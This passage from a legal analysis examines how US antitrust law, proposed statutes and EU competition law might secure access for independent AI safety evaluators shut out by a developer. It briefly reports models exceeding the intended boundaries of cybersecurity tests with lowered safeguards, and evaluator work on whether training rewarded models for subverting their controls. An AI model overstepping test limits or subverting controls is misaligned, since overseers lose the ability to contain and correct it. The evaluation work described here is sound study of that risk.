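The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, shows what such a law might look like. It turns part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the earlier draft would have made CAISI permanent and had it certify the organisations that audit developers. The new bill would instead have an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license them.

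The bill includes an annual audit much like Illinois's but goes further for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safety practices continuously. The developer would have to give this verifier timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information the verifier reasonably needed. The developer could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

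These powers come much closer to those of the telephone regulators. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments and could demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check an earlier finding. A developer that refused access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the US attorney general could ask a court to order compliance. A court could easily find that these provisions create an effective power to compel access for the verifier.

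E's own position would be less clear, because D would still choose which licensed verifier to hire. But the verifier could subcontract part of the assessment to an organisation with specialised expertise, and the bill does not require D's consent for this. If the verifier hired E to study the checkpoints, D would have to cooperate with the evaluator it had turned away. D could cite this possibility as a reason to dismiss E's antitrust claim, although the verifier would have to invite E, and E would have to accept the verifier's confidentiality rules.

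This route might be unavailable to the evaluator with the best antitrust claim. An applicant for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and a subcontractor must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the verifier that hires it. An evaluator that sells monitoring tools to AI companies could find it difficult to meet either requirement. But selling such a tool in competition with D would give E its plausible case that D's refusal harmed competition. If the rules barred E from using the statute, a court should hesitate to hold that the statute had made antitrust law unnecessary.

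The bill touches on competition by requiring Congress's audit office to report each year on the market for verifiers, including barriers to entry. These reports would give E no remedy against D, so they would add little under Part IV. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a much greater power over D than the power to order an audit, but it would not by itself compel D to share anything with E.

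A law modelled on the 1996 Telecommunications Act would have a more certain effect. If it let any qualified evaluator apply to an agency that could order D to grant access and set the terms, E's essential facilities claim would almost certainly fail under Part III. E would lose little if the agency acted promptly, because E could get the checkpoints without proving that D was a monopolist. E's *Aspen Skiing* claim over the closed account could still go ahead.

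Congress could include a clause preserving the antitrust laws, but as in *Trinko*, an ordinary clause would rule out only implied immunity. To save E's essential facilities claim, Congress would have to be more specific, for example by telling courts not to dismiss an antitrust claim on the ground that the plaintiff could seek access under the new law. E would then avoid Part III but would still have to prove every other element.

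Congress could instead pre-empt (override) state AI laws. It has tried before without success, and Duball notes that states have continued to legislate. SB 315 allows for a milder outcome, in which a developer can comply with a federal standard that the state agency considers substantially equivalent. If Congress abolished the state laws without replacing them, D could no longer cite the Illinois audit against E's claim. The public would also lose that audit, which is the only independent one that any US law now requires.

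## What a court ordering access would have to decide

If E won its case today, no agency could set the terms of its access, so the judge would have to. Quoting Areeda, the Supreme Court wrote in *Trinko* that a court should not impose a duty to deal that it cannot "explain or adequately and reasonably supervise". Areeda thought antitrust law should offer no remedy if access would require a court to take on the "day-to-day controls characteristic of a regulatory agency".

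A court has to explain why the developer must deal with the evaluator, and that reason limits what the developer must provide. If the developer broke the law by refusing the evaluator a service that it sells to everyone else, the order should cover that service and little more. Once the order is in force, the court has to supervise it. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant has to do, and a defendant that disobeys risks punishment for contempt. An order to give the evaluator "adequate access" would probably be too vague, and the judge would have to settle every disagreement about what was adequate.

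### The terms of an order

The terms would differ a great deal between D's three refusals:

| What the order must settle | Closed account | Pre-release testing | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Any customer that accepts D's terms | E, and perhaps similar evaluators | Named members of E's staff, after vetting |
| Which models, and when? | Whatever D has on sale | Major new models, a fixed time before release | Chosen points in chosen training runs |
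| Safeguards on or off? | On, as for other customers | Depends on the test | Depends on the test, and some may not exist yet |
| Price and computing power | D's public price | No public price | No public price, and D's staff must help |
| Security | D's standard terms | Confidentiality and limits on who uses the model | Work on D's premises, with no copies |
| Publication | No special rule | After release, with time to fix faults | After D has removed trade secrets |

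An order to reopen the account would be the easiest to supervise, because D's standard terms already cover most of these questions. An order for pre-release testing would be harder to supervise, and an order for access to the checkpoints would be the hardest, because a judge would have to write almost every term.

Even after reopening E's account under a court order, D could close it again when E resumed its tests if D's standard terms forbid customers to get around its safeguards. The court could order D to allow E whatever tests it allows other customers. It would need a separate reason to let E do more, because that would give E a privilege other customers don't have.

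### What OpenAI and its evaluators agreed

The agreements OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce are the closest thing to a draft of the court order E would need for the checkpoints. OpenAI's protocols cover scope, security, conversations with staff, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the time allowed for fixing problems before publication.

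Each evaluator has a different scope. METR will study one training run and can set its own priorities within it, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo Research will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their controls and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept for internal use, and will read their raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and testing.

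The first public dispute was also about scope. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo Research's project. Alex Meinke, the evaluator's head of research, said OpenAI had treated it as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI had promised access to "selected" models and checkpoints, a term that is wide open to disagreement. If a court had ordered the project, a judge might now be deciding how much of a training run an evaluator needs to see to judge whether the training rewarded subversion. This is very close to the work Areeda thought courts should avoid.

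Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the cost of computing power and provides devices and a place to work. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. That is reasonable between willing partners, but D, acting under an order it had fought in court, could use the same power to reject the author of the critical report. A judge would therefore have to limit the grounds for rejection and decide who would rule on them.

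Transluce can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under a court order, the final appeal would be to the judge.

Security matters most when safeguards are off. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two outside testing partners. Such tests sometimes use lowered safeguards, and OpenAI attributed the incidents to the combination of test settings, controls and more capable models. A judge who ordered D to switch off its safeguards for E would therefore have to decide who must contain the model and who may stop a test.

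Evaluators have secrets to protect too. If D can read E's test questions, it could train its next model to pass them. An order that let D monitor everything E did, for security, could therefore make E's tests useless the second time E ran them. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, discusses cryptographic and hardware methods that might protect both sides.

### Publication and conversations with staff

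Terms for publication have improved since the summer. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside evaluators, including time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Under the November terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

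Apollo Research considers it essential to be able to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". It can say how redactions affected its conclusions and which questions it could not assess. Transluce likewise plans to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and whether the refusals mattered. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the board committee will get the full version.

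The rules on conversations with employees are stricter. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion.

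On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements but argues that they do not keep this promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

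The critics are right about the gap, but "employee-like access" would be a poor term for a court order, because an engineer, a lawyer and a receptionist at the same company can see very different things. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, offered a somewhat better benchmark in a September letter. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories, who included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked for the same access as a company's internal assessors, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation and access to the board. A judge could at least find out what D's internal assessors use. But antitrust law may not give E a right to the same access, since a court would normally order only what was needed to restore competition.

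### Access that produces no evidence

A court order could secure access without securing evidence, a distinction drawn in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). A judge can check whether D delivered 40 checkpoints by 1 March much more easily than whether E could learn anything from them. D could deliver every file on time but leave out the records of what its engineers changed between checkpoints, and E might then see that a behaviour had appeared without being able to say why. Researchers at Nightingale have a similar concern about the OpenAI project, and told EconoTimes that the limits on access could leave Apollo Research unable to reach a definitive result.

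The judge could order the developer to supply the missing records, but the developer might then say that only two engineers understand them and that both are busy. Each new requirement makes the evaluator's research more useful and the order harder to supervise. A right to disclose limits on access, like the one Apollo Research negotiated, is a partial solution that is easier to supervise. Although the evaluator would still lack the withheld evidence, the judge would only have to make sure it could tell readers that the developer had withheld it, not decide whether the evaluator needed it.

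### Orders that courts have managed

Judges have sometimes avoided these problems by copying terms the defendant already used. In *Aspen Skiing* the trial judge ordered a joint coupon booklet almost identical to one Ski Co. accepted at its Breckenridge resort. The Ninth Circuit applied the same logic in *MetroNet* when it remarked on ordering a company to sell on its existing public terms. That approach suits E's account well.

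An order requiring only equal treatment suits pre-release testing less well. If D gives five other evaluators ten days with each new model, a judge could order D to give E the same. But D could then cut everyone to two days, or end the programme, without breaking the order. To prevent this, the judge would have to set a minimum, and so decide how long a safety test should take.

Courts have supervised more complicated orders with expert help. The government's case against Microsoft over Windows and internet browsers ended in a 2002 judgment, most of which the parties had agreed to. Microsoft had to disclose certain programming interfaces and license the protocols that let other companies' servers work with Windows. A technical committee of three software experts monitored compliance. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another and those two chose the third. The committee had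 an office on Microsoft's campus and could interview employees and inspect source code.

In some ways the committee members were embedded evaluators, with better access than OpenAI has given anyone. But their job was to help enforce the judgment, and they could not make public statements about their work. E would have little use for such a post, because it wants to publish.

The Microsoft judgment also shows how long supervision can last. It was due to expire after five years, but the court extended parts of it because Microsoft was so slow to produce usable technical documentation, and the last parts expired only in May 2011. Frontier models change much faster than Windows did, so if D took two years to document its checkpoints properly, E would be studying models that were no longer in use.

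In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, chiefly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some of its search index and some data about users' searches with qualified competitors. To qualify, a company must meet security standards, show that it plans to compete in search and pose no risk to national security. The government decides who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee. Mehta narrowed the government's request considerably, limiting the index data to a single snapshot and leaving out advertising data.

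The Google order gives E an example of a court making a company share valuable, confidential and easily copied information. A single snapshot is also much easier to supervise than a continuing supply, and a judge could similarly give E one supervised session with one set of checkpoints. But an evaluator would fail Mehta's test for a qualified competitor unless it planned to compete. Google also appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing in the meantime, and the government filed its own appeal in February. The Microsoft judgment is therefore safer support, because it ran its full course.

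In both cases the government had first proved that the company illegally maintained a monopoly by other means, and its lawyers could help enforce the result. E would have to do much of that work itself. A court can appoint a special master, an outside expert who handles technical disputes for the judge, but it usually makes the parties pay. D could afford this for years, but a small nonprofit might not be able to.

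### A statute instead

A statutory duty would avoid several of these difficulties. Congress could apply it to every large developer without anyone having to prove a monopoly, and an agency could write detailed rules and revise them as models changed. An antitrust judgment would bind D alone, after years of litigation. But a court can act without waiting for Congress, and a legislature may give access to an auditor whom the developer picks, as the state audit laws show.

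Some proposals would regulate how developers treat their customers. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose a law against unjust or unreasonable discrimination between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, access or the versions of a model they can use. The law would resemble the net neutrality rules for internet providers. Their main example is Anthropic's decision to cut back Windsurf's access to Claude, which they say the law would have prevented. They prefer a statute to antitrust suits, which are slow and would have to deal with each developer separately. Ramzanali and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, make a similar case in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026). They argue that a customer should not lose its access for competing with the developer in another business.

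Neither proposal mentions safety evaluators, and D cut off E for criticising it, not for competing. Still, the sample statute in *AI Neutrality* is broad enough to help with the account, because it protects all customers and forbids any "undue or unreasonable preference". E would argue that it was in the same position as other customers who paid the same price and used the model in similar ways. D would reply that a customer who tries to defeat its safeguards is in a different position. D could also rely on an exception evidently meant to let developers act against malicious use and security incidents.

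For pre-release testing, E could cite the ban on discrimination in "version availability". That argument might work if D gave unreleased models to other customers, but the wording fits less well if the other testers are evaluators who buy nothing from D. The proposal almost certainly doesn't cover the checkpoints, because it regulates how developers treat customers of the models they offer.

The sample statute would also make developers publish their policies on denying service. If D's policy contained nothing about critical reports, E could cite that as evidence that D had invented a reason afterwards. Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the law, and suggest that Congress could let private parties sue. Legislators could protect evaluators by adding a sentence that forbids developers to close an account because of good-faith safety testing or the publication of its results. A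 court could enforce that rule without setting a price, choosing a checkpoint or deciding how many days a test should take.

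## When developers refuse evaluators together

So far, E's claims have all concerned D acting alone. Suppose instead that D and two rival developers agree to admit only evaluators on a shared list. After E publishes its critical report, the three companies leave E off the list, and each closes E's account and ends E's pre-release testing.

E could now sue under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements, and would not have to prove that D has a monopoly. If D has 40% of the market for frontier models, that share alone would probably defeat a section 2 claim. But if the two rivals have 25% and 20%, the three companies have 85% between them, and a court would consider what they can do together. E would not need *Aspen Skiing* either, because the right to choose one's customers, recognized in *Colgate*, protects only a company that chooses independently.

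### Admission to the club

The law firm in *Trinko* relied on two older cases about joint refusals, *Terminal Railroad*, which concerned the river crossings at St. Louis, and *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished both in footnote 3. It wrote that joint action "presents greater anticompetitive concerns" and that a judge can remedy it by "simply requiring that the outsider be granted nondiscriminatory admission to the club".

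E's case suggests a reason why joint action is worse, which the footnote does not explain. If D alone shuts E out, a rival with a safer model can gain by letting E test it and advertising the result. If the rival has agreed with D to refuse E, it is no longer free to do that.

*Associated Press* shows how the remedy works. The news agency, a cooperative of newspapers, barred members from passing its news to outsiders and made it very hard for a member's local competitor to join. The courts let the agency keep choosing its members, but it could no longer consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing member. A judge could similarly let D and its rivals keep their list, as long as they assessed E by the same criteria as everyone else.

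Admission to the list would give E only the access that listed evaluators have, so E would not see checkpoints if none of them do. If they can study checkpoints on the developers' premises, E could too, and the existing terms would settle many of the questions a judge would otherwise face. A judge might instead only forbid the agreement and let each developer decide about E for itself. D could then still refuse, leaving E with a section 2 claim against D, although one of D's rivals might give E access.

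### When courts condemn a boycott outright

Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal per se, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then offer a justification, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Joint refusals to deal, often called group boycotts, can fall into either category.

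In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of competing burners, had twice denied a company's gas burner its seal of approval. The company alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved models, that the tests were not objective, and that the utilities would not supply gas to anyone who used the burner. The lower courts dismissed the case, reasoning partly that the loss of one manufacturer had not harmed the public. The Supreme Court reinstated it, treating the alleged refusal to supply gas as a per se violation even if the victim was a single small business.

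The seal alone would have done much less damage, because customers could have ignored it. Access to the models is E's equivalent of the gas. E would have a weak claim if the three developers published a list of recommended evaluators but each remained free to admit others. The list is dangerous because the developers promised to admit nobody else.

The Court later narrowed the per se rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops had formed a cooperative to buy stock together. The cooperative expelled one member, Pacific, without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices, but it lost about $10,000 a year in rebates. The Ninth Circuit held that expelling a member without a fair procedure was illegal per se. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the lack of a hearing did not settle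 whether the expulsion was illegal.

Justice Brennan explained that the Court had usually condemned boycotts outright when companies acted together to cut a competitor off from something it needed to compete. The companies were often dominant and generally had no plausible argument that their conduct increased efficiency. Unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive control of something essential to competition, a court had to examine the actual effects of the expulsion.

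D and its rivals probably have market power together, and only they can supply their own models. But E usually does not compete with them, so the per se rule fits E's claim badly. The rule fits better if E sells a monitoring tool that competes with theirs, or if competing evaluators persuaded the developers to leave E off the list.

### The dentists' X-rays

*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is a closer precedent for most evaluators because it concerned information that customers wanted. In the 1970s, dental insurers tried to hold down costs by paying only for the cheapest adequate treatment, so they asked dentists to send X-rays with their claims. Clerks screened the claims and passed doubtful ones to dentists working for the insurers, who could recommend paying for a less expensive treatment.

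Many Indiana dentists saw these reviews as a threat to their independence and incomes. The state dental association, which included about 85% of practising dentists, organised resistance until it settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1979. Meanwhile, a smaller group founded the Indiana Federation of Dentists, hoping that antitrust law would not apply if they called it a union. The federation forbade its members to submit X-rays with claims. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the city of Anderson and about two-thirds of those around Lafayette.

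The FTC ordered the federation to stop. The Seventh Circuit set that order aside, and the Supreme Court unanimously restored it. Justice White found the policy unlawful under the rule of reason without much difficulty, and did not apply the per se rule. Dentists competing for patients would normally have had a reason to cooperate with the patients' insurers, and the federation removed that reason.

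The federation objected that the FTC had not defined a market or measured the dentists' power in it. White answered that this inquiry only helps courts predict whether an agreement will do harm, and this one already had, because insurers in two areas had gone years without the X-rays they wanted. The FTC also did not have to prove that the agreement made treatment more expensive. White reasoned that when competitors jointly withhold information customers want for judging whether a purchase is worth its price, they are likely enough to disrupt the market that a court may condemn the agreement without such proof.

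The dentists also argued that they were protecting patients, because an X-ray alone is a poor basis for a diagnosis and insurers relying on one might refuse to pay for care that patients needed. White called this an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, because it assumed that customers with more information would make worse choices. He also found no evidence that the insurers' reviews had harmed anyone. Even if the X-rays had been completely useless, the insurers should have been left to discover that and stop asking for them.

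Finally, the federation claimed that letting clerks evaluate X-rays broke Indiana's rules on who may practise dentistry. White replied that competitors cannot justify colluding to stop a practice merely by showing that it may be illegal.

### Test results that buyers want

Suppose an insurer covers businesses against losses caused by AI agents and wants an independent test of each model before it sets a premium. If D and its rivals agree to refuse the test, they are doing almost exactly what the dentists did. Without the agreement, a developer with a safer model would have a good reason to cooperate, because its customers might pay less for insurance.

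Several of the developers' likely defences would fail for the same reasons as the dentists'. The developers could not defend the agreement by arguing that buyers would misread E's results. If they argued that E had broken their terms by trying to get around safeguards, a court could reply that each company can enforce its own terms without the others' help. The risk of leaks is a better defence because it does not depend on keeping buyers ignorant, but the developers would have to explain why separate security rules were not enough.

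The analogy is weaker in other places. The dentists already had the X-rays and only had to mail them, whereas E's results don't exist until E runs its tests. This difference matters little for tests on an ordinary account, but it matters a good deal for checkpoints, which D's staff would have to prepare and explain. The FTC also had evidence that insurers had repeatedly asked for the X-rays. E would need similar evidence, such as contracts or emails in which insurers or business customers asked for its reports.

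A shared list also leaves the listed evaluators free to work. If an insurer is satisfied with their reports, E's exclusion may do little harm. E could best reply with evidence that the developers had dropped the evaluators who found the most faults, leaving buyers with reports that seldom contained bad news. Developers would probably cite *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), in which the Supreme Court required closer scrutiny of dentists' limits on advertising because the rules might have prevented misleading claims. D could say that its list likewise protects buyers from unreliable tests, and E would then have to prove the list's actual effects in more detail.

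Unlike the FTC, E would have to show antitrust injury. This would be easier than when D acted alone, because the three companies aimed their agreement directly at E. Still, the insurer that wanted the report might be a better plaintiff.

### Agreement or coincidence

D and its rivals might each close E's account without any agreement among them. All three could object to the same testing methods, or one could see that another had cut E off and decide to do the same. Section 1 does not forbid either, even if E ends up with no access.

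In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that similar conduct and a bare allegation of agreement were not enough, because each company might have stayed in its own territory for its own reasons. E would need facts that independent decisions could not easily explain. It would help if all three companies closed E's accounts on the same afternoon or gave the same unusual reason, or if one of them had wanted to keep working with E until it heard from the others.

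A government request made to several developers, like the White House's in September over the UK AI Security Institute, is an obvious innocent explanation for parallel refusals, because each company can comply without promising the others anything. Membership of the same industry body is also weak evidence of an agreement, although its meetings would give companies a chance to make one.

The agreement need not be secret or written down, however. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to make cheaper cinemas raise their prices. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's inference of an agreement because each distributor took part knowing that the plan needed the others' cooperation. If D publicly proposed that no leading developer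 should work with E, and its rivals endorsed the proposal and closed E's accounts, E could make a similar argument.

### Standards for evaluators

Developers have legitimate reasons to cooperate on testing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint testing can reveal dangers that one company would miss, and that shared standards make results easier to compare and audit. An accreditation scheme could also spare each developer from having to check every evaluator's security and competence itself.

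The Supreme Court described the danger of such schemes in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A private association wrote an electrical code that many governments adopted as law. When the association considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against it. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Court upheld a verdict against the largest steel producer. It recognised that private standards can help consumers, but only if experts set them on the merits through a procedure that keeps companies with a financial interest from biasing the result.

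D's list would therefore be much safer if D and its rivals did not control it. An independent panel could publish its criteria, let any evaluator apply and explain any rejection. It could reasonably require evaluators to have secure storage and qualified staff, and to give developers time to fix dangerous faults before publication. A rule against "unconstructive" reports would be hard to defend. Most importantly, each developer should remain free to work with evaluators the panel rejected.

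A 2004 federal statute gives some protection to bodies that develop standards through an open and balanced process. Courts must judge their conduct under the rule of reason, and bodies that notify the authorities are generally liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. This protection does not cover the companies that take part, so D could still be liable for using the panel to exclude E.

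### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

A pending case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, could test how section 1 applies to safety agreements between AI developers. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the development of competing models, and they want treble damages and an injunction. The case does not concern evaluators' access, and no court appears to have ruled on it by early December.

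In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that the complaint focuses on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. The plaintiffs say that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to any company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer also argues that private agreements between such companies would make AI more dangerous.

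The complaint contains no internal documents. It relies on executives' public statements and press reports to allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). This resembles *Interstate Circuit*, but executives can agree that the industry ought to slow down without promising to do so themselves. The plaintiffs' somewhat stronger evidence is that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks. His remark leaves out SpaceXAI, and cooperation on safety is not necessarily an agreement on pace.

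Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The complaint uses both statements as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. That inference is fairly weak, since a company may ask for a waiver because the law is unclear. If courts accepted the inference readily, developers would stop asking for waivers.

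### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Officials have mostly resisted an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation and an exemption at the same time. The FTC, which he chairs, would be the natural agency to bring another case like the one against the dentists. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and federal regulators for an exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay.

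The idea of an antitrust exemption has had some support in Congress. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But according to the *Buist* complaint, Congress had not enacted an exemption by the time the plaintiffs sued. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

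Companies may not need an exemption for much of what they want to do. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can already ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The developers would learn whether the government objected to their list, though E could still sue. Felstead replies to this kind of argument that even an unfounded fear of antitrust law can deter useful cooperation. The two federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024.

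The effect of an exemption on E's claim would depend largely on how Congress worded it. An exemption that covered only the exchange of safety information would leave the claim intact, because the three developers did more than exchange information. One that covered any agreement "relating to AI safety" could protect the shared list, since D would say that it had excluded E for security reasons. Congress could prevent this by stating that the exemption does not cover agreements to deny an evaluator access or to restrict what it publishes.

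## How European competition law treats the same refusal

D also sells its models in Europe, so E could complain to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law. E would have a better chance of getting its account reopened there, because European courts are more willing than US courts to make a dominant company keep serving an existing customer. The checkpoints would still be hard to get. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand access to AI models for its own evaluations, but this helps E only if the Commission picks E to carry one out.

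### Dominance and the banana distributor

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. Its examples of abuse include limiting technical development "to the prejudice of consumers" and treating similar customers differently in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage.

A company can be dominant under EU law with a smaller market share than US courts usually require to find monopoly power. In *United Brands* (1978), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, found United Brands dominant with 40 to 45% of the market, partly because its competitors were much smaller. In *AKZO* (1991), it held that a 50% share is normally enough by itself. D might therefore be dominant in Europe without having monopoly power in the United States. E would still have to define the market, and open-weight models and easy switching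 would cause the same problems as before.

*United Brands* is also E's best European precedent for the closed account. In 1973 United Brands stopped supplying Olesen, a Danish firm that ripened and distributed its bananas, because Olesen had taken part in an advertising campaign for a competing brand. The Court held that a dominant company cannot cut off a long-standing customer that follows normal commercial practice and places ordinary orders. Such a company may defend its interests, but its response must be proportionate, and cutting off Olesen would have discouraged other distributors from promoting competing brands.

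D also cut off a paying customer to punish it. But Olesen had helped a competitor, while E only published a report, so E would need to show that its reports lead buyers to competing models. D would also argue that attempts to get around a model's safeguards are not ordinary orders.

### The Bronner conditions

The Court of Justice is much more cautious when a company asks for something it has never had. Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper with a small circulation, and wanted the country's largest newspaper group to deliver it to subscribers' homes. In *Bronner* (1998) the Court said that the group's refusal would be an abuse only if:

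1. it was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner in the daily newspaper market;
2. the group had no objective justification for it;
3. home delivery was indispensable to Bronner's business, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner could distribute his newspaper by post and through shops and kiosks instead of using the group's delivery network. He would have had to show that a second network was not viable even for a newspaper as large as the group's, so it was not enough that his own sold too few copies to pay for one.

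E would have to meet these conditions to get the checkpoints. E could easily show that nothing else reveals how D's model developed. But *Bronner* requires that access be indispensable to E's business, and an evaluator that can study other developers' models, or D's finished ones, can operate without the checkpoints. E would face the same difficulty under the essential facilities doctrine in the United States.

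### New products and Microsoft's server protocols

When a refusal concerns intellectual property, the Court of Justice also requires that it keep a new product that consumers want off the market. In *Magill* (1995), three broadcasters refused to let an Irish publisher print their programme listings in a single weekly television guide. Each broadcaster published a guide to its own channels, but nobody sold a complete one. The Court found an abuse, partly because viewers wanted a complete guide and the refusal prevented it. In *IMS Health* (2004), the Court confirmed that a company seeking a compulsory copyright licence must intend to offer such a new product.

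*Microsoft v Commission* (2007) made this condition easier to satisfy. In 1998 Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft for the information its server software needed to work smoothly with Windows computers, and Microsoft refused. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million in 2004 and ordered it to disclose the information. The EU's second-highest court, now called the General Court, upheld that part of the decision in 2007. Nobody had identified a specific new product that the refusal had blocked, but the court thought it enough that competitors could not develop better server software, because Article 102 also mentions limits on technical development. The court also thought a risk to effective competition was enough, even if a few competitors survived in small niches.

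Microsoft argued that disclosure would weaken its incentive to innovate, but the court found this argument too vague. In the United States, Novell made a partly similar complaint about Windows interfaces and lost because it could not show that Microsoft had sacrificed profit, a requirement that European law does not have.

E could argue that an independent report on D's model is a product that D does not and cannot offer. Such a report resembles the complete television guide in *Magill*, which also depended on information that only the broadcasters had. But the broadcasters were protecting sales of their own guides. If D sells no evaluations, E's refusal claim is weaker, even if its reports would be new.

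### When a regulatory duty helps the claimant

Slovak Telekom owned the local lines that connect Slovak homes to the telephone network, and regulation required it to let competitors use them. In 2014 the Commission found that the company and its parent, Deutsche Telekom, had abused a dominant position. Capacity Media's *Refusing to deal outright* describes the charges that Slovak Telekom offered access on unreasonable terms and squeezed its competitors' margins from 2005 to 2010. The company replied that, under *Bronner*, the Commission should have proved that the lines were indispensable.

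The Court of Justice rejected this argument in March 2021, for reasons explained in Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *How indispensable is the indispensability criterion in cases of refusal to supply* (2021). The regulation prevented Slovak Telekom from refusing access, and it had not refused, but it still set the conditions of access. The case was therefore about unfair conditions, and *Bronner* applies only to refusals.

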